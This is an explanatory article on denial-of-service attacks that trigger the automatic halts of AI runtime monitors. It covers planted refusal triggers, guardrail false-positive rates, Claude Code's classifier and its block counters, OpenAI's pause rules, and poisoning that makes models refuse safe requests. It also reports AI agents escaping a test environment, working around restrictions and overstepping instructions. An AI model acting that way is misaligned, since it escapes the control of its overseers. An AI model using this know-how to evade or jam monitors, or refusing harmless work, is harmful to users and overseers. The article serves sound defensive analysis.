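# Denial of service through the automatic shutdowns of AI runtime monitors

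## Runtime monitors, automatic halts and denial of service

A runtime monitor is software that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity while the system runs, and can raise an alarm or intervene. Many monitors can stop the system without waiting for a person. Any such automatic stop, from one blocked action to the shutdown of a whole workload, is a halt. An attacker who can trigger halts at will can make the system unusable for its legitimate users, which security engineers call denial of service. An induced halt is one that an attacker deliberately causes while the system is working harmlessly.

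In June 2026, a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, contained a block of plain English above the malicious code. The attacker had worded it to resemble classified documents about weapon systems. The text was aimed at AI models checking whether the package was safe, and had no effect on the computer itself. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gave the file to several models, including Claude running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for reading, writing and running software. A safety layer around the model reacted to the weapons text, stopped the analysis and returned a refusal. This was an induced halt, because reading malware in order to report it is ordinary defensive work.

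Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, got the same refusal from Claude in every configuration. Google's Gemini stopped when he called it through its programming interface, but the Gemini chatbot detected the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code. In the blocked cases, the models had begun to describe the malware before a refusal replaced their partial answers. Cohen concludes that the outcome depended on whether there was a safety layer in front of the analysis, and hardly at all on how capable the model was. The two Gemini results are the best support for this. The other comparisons are weaker evidence because the products differ in their models as well as their safety layers. All the results come from one file and depend on settings that vendors can change.

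The trick also works only in a narrow set of cases. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers at the security company Socket, who expect it to work on weak pipelines that give a file to a language model first without marking the contents as untrusted. Pattern-matching rules and checks on a program's behaviour still catch the malware.

### Guardrails and their errors

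The safety layer in Cohen's test was a guardrail, a runtime monitor that returns an allow or block verdict on a single request or action before it goes ahead. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a guardrail works with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the guardrail receives the proposal together with the user's task, everything the agent has observed, its memory and its earlier actions. The agent waits for the verdict, then acts if it is "allow" and stops or makes another plan if it is "block".

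Some guardrails apply fixed rules to keywords, tool names or permissions. Others use a classifier, a model that computes a harm score and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Zhou and colleagues focus mainly on guardrails that are language models, which write an analysis and then a verdict. All three kinds may have to process untrusted content, meaning text or data from outside parties, such as web pages, files, emails and tool results. An outsider can therefore get text to a monitor by writing a web page, without access to the machine the monitor runs on.

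A model can also refuse a request by itself, because its developer trained it to. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) uses "safeguard" for both trained refusals and external guardrails, and a user may be unable to tell which one stopped a request. The operator can often replace or reconfigure an external guardrail, but a trained refusal is part of the model.

Monitors make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm or block on harmless activity, and a false negative is harmful activity that the monitor lets through. Lowering a classifier's threshold generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives. False positives are especially disruptive for agents because they face so many checks. Even without an attack, a guardrail that wrongly blocks one harmless action in a thousand will interrupt about 18 per cent of tasks that take 200 actions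 each, if its errors are independent.

Monitors also differ in what triggers an alarm. Anomaly detection flags a departure from normal behaviour, as when an agent that has always worked in one folder suddenly reads hundreds of others. Classification against a policy flags anything on a list of forbidden activities, however common it is. Older security tools mix the two. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes network intrusion detection systems, which look for abnormal traffic. Experts traditionally wrote rules for these systems that defined both normal behaviour and intrusions. Because the rules often missed new intrusions, researchers added models that learn from examples of good and bad traffic.

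To trigger a false alarm in a policy classifier, an attacker must plant material that looks forbidden to the classifier. To trigger one in an anomaly detector, the attacker may only need to make the agent do something legitimate but unusual. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that anomaly detection for security needs very low rates of both false positives and false negatives, and that trying to meet all these demands together leaves models open to adversarial attack.

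### How much stops at once

The scope of a halt is how much it stops at once. The smallest halt blocks a single action, and the agent may find another way to do its task. When a whole turn is refused, the user loses the entire reply. The refusal can also disrupt the software around the model. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that when a classifier interrupts a streamed reply from Claude 4 and later models, the application receives a "refusal" code and no message to show the user.

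Ending a session also stops the rest of the task. Anthropic had published a test string that forces a refusal, so that developers could check how their programs handle one, and for a time the string also worked when it appeared in third-party text. aphyr, in *Blocking Claude*, found that Claude ended conversations in which it read a page containing the string. clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, describes a scheduled agent whose session died every time it fetched a Wikipedia discussion page where someone had planted it. The session gave no error, so the failure looked like a timeout or a bug, and finding the cause took twelve hours. This is a single self-published account, though the behaviour fits what Frichette documents. Frichette adds that if an application stores the conversation and resends it with each request, one entry that triggers a refusal blocks every later turn until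 somebody removes it. Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026.

Suspending an account stops every session its owner runs. NIST lists banning users whose intentions appear malicious among the possible responses to prompt attacks, and such a ban can outlast the activity that triggered it. A halt can also spread across customers or departments through a shared service. Zhou and colleagues found that one poisoned document could occupy a guardrail shared by several agents, leaving the other agents' requests queued behind it. The broadest halt stops every running copy of an agent or model under one operator's control. An operator might well want that power on discovering that a model has been compromised, but it is dangerous to have it triggered automatically by an alarm that an outsider can set off.

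Halting only one session limits the damage from a single false alarm, but it gives less protection when the trigger is in a document that every session reads. Each session then halts separately, which affects users in much the same way as stopping the whole fleet.

### Failing closed and failing open

Operators also have to decide what happens when a monitor gives no clear answer. A system that fails closed stops the activity when the monitor raises an alarm, when its result is uncertain, or when it is overloaded or unavailable. A system that fails open lets the activity continue when the monitor's result is uncertain or the monitor is overloaded or unavailable. Zhou and colleagues show why neither setting solves the problem. If an operator caps how long a guardrail may reason and an attacker's text pushes it to the cap, failing open lets the unchecked action go ahead, while failing closed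 denies service to the legitimate user. Which does less damage depends on what the system was doing.

A chain of programs can fail closed at one step and open at another. In the Shai-Hulud case, the guardrail failed closed by stopping the analysis when it was triggered. Cohen worries about the automated scanner that calls the model and treats "no answer" as "nothing found". That scanner fails open, so the model's refusal lets the malicious package pass, even though each setting might look reasonable to the engineer responsible for it.

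### Attacks on integrity and attacks on availability

Most research on defeating detectors concerns attacks they miss. Barreno and colleagues call these integrity attacks, in which the attacker gets an intrusion classified as normal (a false negative). In an availability attack, the attacker causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. Later summaries tend to simplify this definition. A textbook hosted by eCampusOntario, for example, defines availability attacks as those that raise the number of false positives. The simpler definition is more useful for monitors that halt systems automatically, because a false negative does not trigger a halt.

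Barreno and colleagues also classify attacks by how they influence the detector and how specific they are. A causative attack alters the detector through its training data, while an exploratory attack probes the finished detector or analyses it offline. Either kind may be targeted at particular cases or indiscriminate. Their main example of an availability attack is causative, with an adversary mistraining an intrusion detector until it rejects many legitimate web connections. The exploratory version, carried out at run time, gets only a brief entry in their table, about finding inputs that the learner misclassifies. The Shai-Hulud text and the planted test string belong under that entry, because neither required altering any training data.

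NIST defines an availability breakdown as interference that disrupts other users' timely and consistent access to a system's outputs or functions. It separates this from an integrity violation, which makes the system perform against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants, and from misuse enablement, which circumvents restrictions set by the system's owner. An induced halt can count as an integrity violation or an availability breakdown, depending on where one draws the boundary of the system. The attacker has made the guardrail return the wrong verdict, which violates its integrity, and that verdict has stopped the agent, which makes it unavailable to the user.

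NIST covers availability attacks through planted text, such as instructions that send the model off on a time-consuming task, forbid it to use certain tools, or garble its output format. These examples all target the model itself. In the same document, NIST lists automatic termination of a harmful interaction among its mitigations and warns that detection systems are also vulnerable to attack. It does not say in that passage that an attacker might want to cause the termination.

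### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

Untrusted content is the easiest thing for an attacker to control. In the threat model of Zhou and colleagues, the attacker can publish a web page, add a file to a public code repository or send a message that an agent may later read, but cannot choose the user's task, force the agent to visit the page or alter the guardrail. Frichette lists places to plant text, including support tickets, program logs and group chats where one participant can affect the shared history.

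An attacker with a user account can send requests directly, but this mostly halts the attacker's own sessions, which is useful if those sessions are under scrutiny. To halt someone else's sessions, the attacker needs to get content into that person's requests. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who alters the prompt template, the standard text that the victim's software wraps around each request. The attacker does this by exploiting a software flaw or by tricking the victim into installing a bad template. They also consider an attacker who controls training data through an insider, a third-party fine-tuning service or a malicious dataset offered for download. Poisoned examples can teach a model to refuse harmless requests in general, or only those containing a chosen phrase. Finally, an attacker can tie up a monitor that has to examine every request by sending many requests, or a few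 that take a lot of computation.

NIST classifies attacks as white-box, gray-box or black-box, depending on whether the attacker has full, partial, or little to no knowledge of the system. White-box attacks are realistic when an operator uses a guardrail whose parameters are public. Even a black-box attacker learns something from each response. Barreno and colleagues point out that a message such as "Request denied" helps an attacker work out what a detector accepts, and that an attacker with access to a widely deployed detector can test inputs on it before using them elsewhere. They were concerned with intrusions, but an attacker can also test inputs meant to trigger false alarms this way.

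People may have several motives for triggering a halt. One is sabotage, and Frichette describes the test string as a kill switch for any workflow that needs the model's output to finish. Someone with something to hide may also want to end an inspection early. The security researcher Olejnik gives the example of an automated assessment of a design document or source code, where a trigger in a comment or footer ends the run before the checks execute. Other people only want to keep an AI system away from their own web pages, as aphyr did with the string. Extortion is also possible, since anyone who can repeatedly stop a company's agents can demand payment to leave them alone, but neither Cohen nor Frichette reports such a demand.

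In 2006, Barreno and colleagues raised the possibility of a slower attack, in which an adversary may degrade a detector until its administrators are forced to switch it off. The attacker then uses the halts to get the monitor switched off, and gains most afterwards, when harmful activity is no longer monitored.

### False alarms and missing verdicts

An attacker can induce a halt in two ways. The first is to make the monitor return a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues express this aim with a function f that equals 1 when the safeguard judges a request unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a harmless user prompt u and the normal template t, f(u + t) = 0. The attacker looks for an altered template t′ such that f(u + t′) = 1, ideally for every harmless prompt a user might send. The safeguard then rejects the request, even though the user's words are unchanged and the request is still harmless.

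In the second route, the guardrail returns no verdict or returns it too late to be useful. Zhou and colleagues measure this by dividing the length of the guardrail's reasoning with the planted text by its length without it. The attack succeeds when this ratio passes a chosen threshold or the delay exceeds the operator's limit. Even an accurate guardrail is vulnerable, because it may delay the agent too long before reaching the right verdict.

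The choice between failing open and failing closed affects only those of these routes that leave the system without a verdict. In those cases, an operator who fails open can keep the service running, but some actions will go through unchecked. The choice has no effect on a confident false alarm, because the monitor has returned "block" and a system that follows its monitor's verdicts will stop.

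## How deployed monitors decide to halt

Monitors do not always stop a system as soon as they detect something suspicious. Many count alarms, so that repeated alarms have a larger effect than a single one. Some take a milder step than stopping the system, such as messaging an engineer or handing the request to a weaker model. OpenAI and Anthropic have documented their monitors in enough detail for an outsider to trace a signal most of the way from input to response, but they leave out the scores at which their detectors fire.

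### OpenAI's monitors and the 30-minute rule

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded the monitoring of its own research, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes a large set of internal values called activations. Detectors that OpenAI calls activation classifiers read these values at every token. When a classifier flags something, the case goes to a series of automated investigators, which use more computing power as the case escalates. They examine the model's tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

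OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A harmless run could therefore stop about an hour after the system first flags a concern, if both steps take the full 30 minutes.

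Under this rule, an ambiguous case leads to a pause just as a confirmed one does. An attacker would therefore only need to trigger an alarm that takes the engineers more than half an hour to explain. In August 2026, however, an outsider had few ways to do so. The rule covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. From 7 August, OpenAI also monitored all tool use by Astra, which it had not yet released. Pauses would mostly have interrupted the company's own research, in environments that it was also isolating more strictly from the internet.

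OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers (the computing power used to run models), though this varies widely between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company will not bill customers for the extra compute. OpenAI's post gives no figures for how often the system pages staff or how many alarms are false, so it is hard to judge how much harmless work the rule interrupts.

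OpenAI also wants to automate the last step, the pause itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company confirmed this in a letter to two members of the US Congress on 2 September. The stated end goal is a system of graded responses, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. At the time of the letter, people still did the pausing. Automating that step would save up to half an hour when an alarm is genuine, but it would also remove the only point at which a person can recognise a false alarm before the work stops. The automated investigators would therefore have to be good enough to recognise false alarms themselves.

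OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session but leaves the user to decide whether it resumes. OpenAI had suspended internal use of a model built for very long tasks because it kept working around restrictions. Sometimes each step looked acceptable and only the sequence was a problem, so the new monitor reviews the whole session as it unfolds. It can pause the session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

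OpenAI tested the safeguards for false negatives by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. On false positives, OpenAI says only that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has kept tuning the system to interrupt less. A false alarm causes little disruption if the user is there to override it. But people run long tasks so that they can do something else, and a session that pauses at midnight may stay paused until morning.

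### What Claude Code's classifier reads

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a guardrail model called the classifier decides in the user's place. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscriptions from 14 August. Its documentation, *Permission modes*, now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

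An action reaches the classifier only if earlier checks have not settled it. The user's rules come first, and can allow an action, forbid it or require Claude Code to ask the user. Claude Code then approves most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside services. By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside addresses.

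The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the project. Claude Code strips out the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might write a persuasive justification for a bad action, and that hostile content enters through tool results. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to some address and the agent tries to do it, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the upload because the user did not ask for one. Without the tool results, however, the classifier cannot check where the agent got a detail. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the job's name came from a real query or the agent made it up.

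Keeping untrusted content away from the monitor also closes the most direct way to cause a false alarm. Text like the weapons passage in the Shai-Hulud worm would not reach this classifier merely because the agent had opened the file. However, Anthropic's promise to withhold tool results covers the classifier requests that Claude Code sends itself, and in many sessions the company's server now reviews the actions instead. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, which sits in the project and may have several authors. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, an instruction such as "never force push" in that file steers the classifier as well as the agent. Someone who can edit the file could presumably add prohibitions that interfere with ordinary work.

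A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. If it detects what looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, it adds a warning and lets the content through. An attacker can probably trigger this probe quite easily, since it scans whatever the attacker has written, but a false alarm only adds a needless warning.

### Two stages and their errors

The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token that means block or allow. If the answer is "block", the second stage takes the same input and is instructed to reason carefully before deciding. Anthropic sets the threshold through the wording of the prompt and has not published a score with a cut-off. It can make the first stage block more readily than the second by changing one instruction.

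Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless calls. Adding the second stage, which can release calls the first has flagged, cut this to 0.4 per cent. The second stage also releases some calls that it should block. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the share that got through rose from 6.6 per cent after the first stage to 17 per cent after both. On 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft, it rose from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent. The set of 52 is too small for a precise rate, but the share rose in both sets, and Anthropic evidently accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

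At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a task with 200 checked actions has a 55 per cent chance of at least one false block, if errors are independent. Ending the session at every block would make long tasks impractical, so Anthropic made the response to a single block mild. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get round the block. A false positive usually leads to only one retry.

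The one customer figure comes from the payroll company Gusto, where Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May 2026 had included a denial. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and does not slow legitimate tasks. The figure is weak evidence for both claims because it does not separate justified blocks from mistaken ones. It would fit a block rate of 0.4 per cent if a typical session had about 26 checked actions.

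### Why an independent test found 19.8 per cent

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same product and got a very different false positive rate. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 system administration requests, such as deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services or clearing out stored files. The requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how many things they might affect and whether they concern a high-impact system. For each request, a fixed rule determines which targets the user has authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in isolated containers with auto mode on, and attempted 253 actions that would change something.

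Under the researchers' rule, 111 of the 253 actions were safe, and auto mode blocked 22 of them (19.8 per cent). Many of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which Claude Code approves without running the classifier. The classifier judged 160 actions, of which 69 were safe, and it blocked 22 of those 69 (31.9 per cent).

Most of the gap between these results and Anthropic's 0.4 per cent probably comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic sampled whatever its employees were doing, and presumably little of that came close to a forbidden action. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, so the classifier had to make many close decisions. They warn that their error rates are not directly comparable with those from everyday traffic, and their results do not show that Anthropic's figure is wrong.

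The two tests also counted different things. Ji and colleagues left out read-only actions, while Anthropic describes its sample only as tool calls. If that sample includes file reads and edits that skip the classifier, the 0.4 per cent partly reflects actions the classifier could not have blocked.

The researchers and Anthropic may not agree on what counts as a false positive. In one version of the benchmark's wording, the user says only that a stale job "could use attention", and the researchers' rule counts cancelling that job as authorised. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it might consider some of the 22 blocks correct. The labels are also imperfect. Another Claude model sorted the actions into safe and unsafe, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of a sample of 50.

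The rate's variation within the benchmark matters more for induced halts than its average. Auto mode blocked 9.2 per cent of safe actions when a request concerned a low-impact system, and 34.8 per cent when it concerned a high-impact one, such as a production queue. Caution around production systems is sensible, but it makes the verdict on a harmless action depend heavily on its surroundings, including the names of the systems involved. According to Anthropic's guide, the classifier by default treats any host whose name contains "prod" as sensitive. Ji and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit this.

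Both sets of numbers come from an earlier version of the product. The classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic measured it, and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic has also given it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In its August announcement, the company discusses missed attacks at length but gives no new false positive rate.

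### The two counters

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode pauses when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total during a session. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user for approval, and if the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users cannot change either limit. Successful actions do not reset the total, which returns to zero only after it has caused a pause.

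It is possible to work out how often ordinary errors would trip these limits. Suppose that every checked action is harmless, that each has the same chance *p* of a block, and that the errors are independent. The twentieth block then comes after 20/*p* actions on average. For three blocks in a row, the average is

1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³.

The formula can be derived by adding one block at a time. A single block takes E₁ = 1/*p* actions on average. To get two in a row, the session must first reach one block and then have one more action checked. That action is blocked with probability *p*, and otherwise the count starts over. The average for two in a row is therefore E₂ = E₁ + 1 + (1 − *p*)E₂, which gives E₂ = (E₁ + 1)/*p*. Repeating the step for a third block gives the formula.

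| Chance of a block per action | Average actions until 20 blocks | Average actions until three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (both stages, Anthropic's traffic) | 5,000 | about 16 million |
| 8.5% (first stage alone) | 235 | about 1,800 |
| 19.8% (AmPermBench, all safe actions) | 101 | 159 |
| 50% | 40 | 14 |
| 100% | 20 | 3 |

At the everyday block rate of 0.4 per cent, an ordinary session should not reach either limit. A very long one might reach 20 blocks by chance, but practically none would have three in a row. Once the block rate passes about 26 per cent, sessions reach the limit of three sooner, on average, than the limit of 20.

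The assumption that errors are independent is clearly wrong after a block, because the agent tries again, often with a similar action, and whatever confused the classifier is still there. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Suppose, for illustration, that the first block still has a 0.4 per cent chance, but each attempt straight after a block has a 50 per cent chance of being blocked too. Three blocks in a row would then take about 1,000 actions on average, so the 16 million calculated for independent errors offers little reassurance.

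An attacker can trigger the limit of three by making the agent run into the same mistaken block repeatedly for a short stretch, without raising the block rate for the whole session. The attacker can reach the limit of 20 more slowly, because successful actions do not reduce the total and the blocks can be hours apart.

Correct blocks also count towards the pause, such as when a web page persuades the agent to attempt something forbidden. Anthropic intends this, since it describes the limits as a backstop against a compromised agent that keeps pushing towards a bad outcome. An attacker who can steer the agent could therefore interrupt its work even if the classifier had no false positives.

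The resulting pause affects only one session, and a user who is present can end it by approving one action. If the pauses recur, however, the user is back to answering prompts, and Anthropic found that users approve 97 per cent of those.

### When nobody is present or no verdict arrives

Developers also run Claude Code unattended, for example in an automated job that tests new code overnight. These runs, which Anthropic calls headless, have no user to ask when a limit is reached. In the original design, Claude Code ended the process at that point. Anyone able to cause three blocks in a row would therefore have had a reliable way to stop the whole job.

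Anthropic has since changed the rule. According to its current documentation, when repeated blocks reach a limit in a headless run, the blocked action does not go ahead but the agent keeps working. In recent versions, headless runs also start in manual mode by default, and Claude Code then refuses any action that needs approval and was not approved in advance.

The newer rule removes an easy way to halt a headless run, but the task can still fail. A job that cannot upload its results has effectively failed, even if the process ends normally. The owner may also find out later than they would after a crash, as happened with clawtom's scheduled agent.

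Sometimes the classifier gives no verdict, and Claude Code then fails closed, meaning it denies the action. Anthropic lists several causes. The classifier's reply may be unreadable, a network gateway may cut off the server's response, or the server's check may time out. Because the classifier is itself a language model, a separate safety check can also refuse the request that Claude Code sends to it. This is the same problem as in Cohen's malware test, except that here one guardrail stops another from working.

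Some of these denials are hard to notice. When a safety check refuses the classifier's request or the reply is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action without the usual notification and leaves it off the list of recent blocks. Refusals by the safety check also don't count towards the limits of three and 20, so they can't trigger a pause that would bring in the user. If the server fails to return a verdict ten times in a row, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn.

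According to Anthropic's documentation of error messages, Claude Code retries temporary failures, such as an overloaded server, up to ten times, with growing pauses, before it shows an error. If the classifier's model stays unavailable, Claude Code displays a message that auto mode "cannot determine the safety" of the action. A classifier outage can therefore block shell commands and network requests while the main model is working normally. File reads and most edits in the working folder continue because the classifier doesn't check them.

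Claude Code is less strict about reports from subagents, which are agents that do part of another agent's task. The classifier reviews a subagent's work before the other agent reads its report, but if the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report anyway, with a note that the work needs checking. Claude Code thus fails closed before an action but fails open, with a warning, afterwards. This seems reasonable, because the classifier has already had the chance to block each of the subagent's actions, and withholding the report would waste finished work.

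### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. Instead of refusing a flagged request, the system passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes flag harmless requests.

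That rate counts sessions and includes both justified and mistaken flags, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.4 per cent for Claude Code. For a rough comparison, if a session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, 5 per cent of sessions would correspond to about one request in 390.

In a later post about Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic says they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so as to miss fewer dangerous ones. The company calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request now has to look very clearly safe to get through. The classifiers are not meant to block log analysis, incident response or taking malware apart to study it, but Anthropic accepts that they will sometimes do so.

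A wide margin probably makes an attack easier, because a harmless request already near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it. Security staff make such requests all day and also handle files written by attackers. An attacker would gain less from triggering a fallback than a refusal, because a weaker model, Opus 4.8, continues the work. How much less depends on whether that model can do the task.

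Fallback rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. An organisation whose work resembles that benchmark would in effect always be using Opus 4.8, even without an attacker.

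Anthropic seems to have reduced the problem in a later model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Opus 5 hands cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does. A probe checks the model's activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second stage. OpenAI's research monitoring also begins with a detector on the model's internal activity, then examines whatever is flagged more closely.

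## Text crafted to make a safe request look unsafe

In a study they posted in October 2024 and revised in April 2025, Zhang and colleagues searched for short pieces of text that an attacker can add to almost any request, however harmless, to make a guardrail reject it. Most attacks on guardrails instead try to get a harmful request accepted.

In their notation, f is the safeguard's verdict (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), and the attacker changes the template from t to t′. The full goal also covers an attacker who tampers with the safeguard itself, changing f to f′. For every user prompt u in a set M of safe prompts, the attacker wants

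f(u + t) = 0 and f′(u + t′) = 1.

The first condition excludes requests that the safeguard would have rejected without the attack. Few attacks block every prompt in M, so the researchers report a success rate, which is the share of safe prompts that the safeguard flags during the attack.

The paper covers four attackers. Two alter the template, with either white-box or black-box access to the safeguard. The other two poison the safeguard's fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of examples) so that the safeguard refuses either in general or when the template contains a phrase the attacker inserted.

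### Searching for a short, obscure trigger

Pasting an openly harmful request into the template is the crudest way to cause a false alarm, and anyone who opened the file would notice it. Zhang and colleagues start with such a request from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. Their program then shortens the text and makes it harder to recognise, while checking that it still triggers the safeguard.

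In each round, the program makes several altered copies of the current text. The white-box version uses the safeguard's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output, to pick replacement tokens that push the verdict towards "unsafe". It also deletes tokens that contribute little to the verdict. The program adds each copy to a batch of safe prompts, discards the copies that trigger too few alarms, and keeps the one with the lowest value of

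L = E + 0.0001*n*² + 0.1*s*.

E is low when the safeguard is likely, on average across the batch, to answer "unsafe". Here *n* is the number of characters in the text, and *s* measures how close its meaning is to that of the harmful request it came from. The length is squared, so long texts are heavily penalised. An existing search method produced texts averaging about 179 characters, which adds 3.2 to the total, while the researchers' method averaged about 40, which adds only 0.16.

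A black-box attacker has no gradients, so that version of the program replaces, deletes and reorders whole words at random and counts the alarms.

The finished text is usually a meaningless string of words, often with a few fragments of violent or criminal vocabulary. Some of the alarms may therefore be correct, since operators want a guardrail to flag unsafe content. The study's strictest setting, which bans a list of toxic words, provides some evidence that the alarms are false. The attack on Llama Guard 3 still succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time under that setting, though the text grew to about 49 characters.

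### Results on guard models and chat models

The safe prompts came from public collections of general questions, programming tasks and exam problems in mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The researchers set some prompts aside for testing and averaged each result over 20 runs. They attacked three generations of Llama Guard, a guardrail model whose parameters Meta publishes, and three chat models trained to refuse unsafe requests: Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

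When the attacker could use only English words, adding about 30 characters to the end of a request made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4 per cent of safe requests. The table gives the success rates without this restriction, by the position of the attacker's text in the request.

| Target and attacker's access | At the end | At the start | At a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, white-box | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
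| Llama Guard 2, white-box | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, white-box | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna, white-box | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, black-box | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5, black-box | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o, black-box | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

Llama Guard became easier to attack with each generation, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that its developers paid too little attention to false positives. The first version was much less vulnerable than the third when the crafted text was inserted at random positions in a request, but almost as vulnerable when the text came at the end. The first version may just have been less sensitive to anything in the middle of a request, in which case it would also have been worse at finding harmful content there.

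The attack worked best when the user's own prompt was short, as with the general questions, which typically had fewer than 300 characters. It was less successful on logic and programming problems, which often had more than 1,000.

The black-box attack still worked against Llama Guard 3, with texts of only about 12 characters, but it mostly failed against GPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers suggest that these models resist the attack because they reason before answering, which is doubtful for GPT-4o because it has no separate reasoning stage. The difference in task may matter more. A guard model checks whether a message contains anything unsafe, so a few alarming fragments can decide the verdict, while a chat model is meant to help and can ignore a few words that make no sense.

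An attacker can also develop the text on an open model and use it against a different one. Text optimised on Llama Guard 3 succeeded 65.8 per cent of the time on Llama Guard 2, 54.8 per cent on Vicuna and 27.8 per cent on the first Llama Guard, but only 0.7 per cent on GPT-4o. The attacker did better against a closed model like GPT-4o by experimenting on it directly, though neither approach worked well.

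### Teaching a model to refuse

The researchers carried out the fine-tuning attacks through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each poisoned example paired a safe request with an apology and a refusal. Ten examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4 per cent of safe requests.

In the version with a trigger phrase, some examples paired the phrase with a refusal, and the rest gave normal answers without it. With 20 examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8 per cent of safe requests containing the phrase. The paper's headline claim that 20 examples can make ChatGPT deny 78 per cent of requests comes from this result. GPT-4o was much more resistant, refusing 2.3 per cent after the simpler attack and 12.5 per cent when the trigger phrase was present.

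A trigger phrase can be an ordinary, polite instruction, because the model has learned to associate it with refusing. Someone inspecting the template would have no reason to remove it. But the attacker must be able to alter the model's training data, and anyone with that much access could do worse things than make the model refuse. The attack makes most sense for someone who wants an outage that looks like the result of an overly cautious developer.

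### What the tested defences cost

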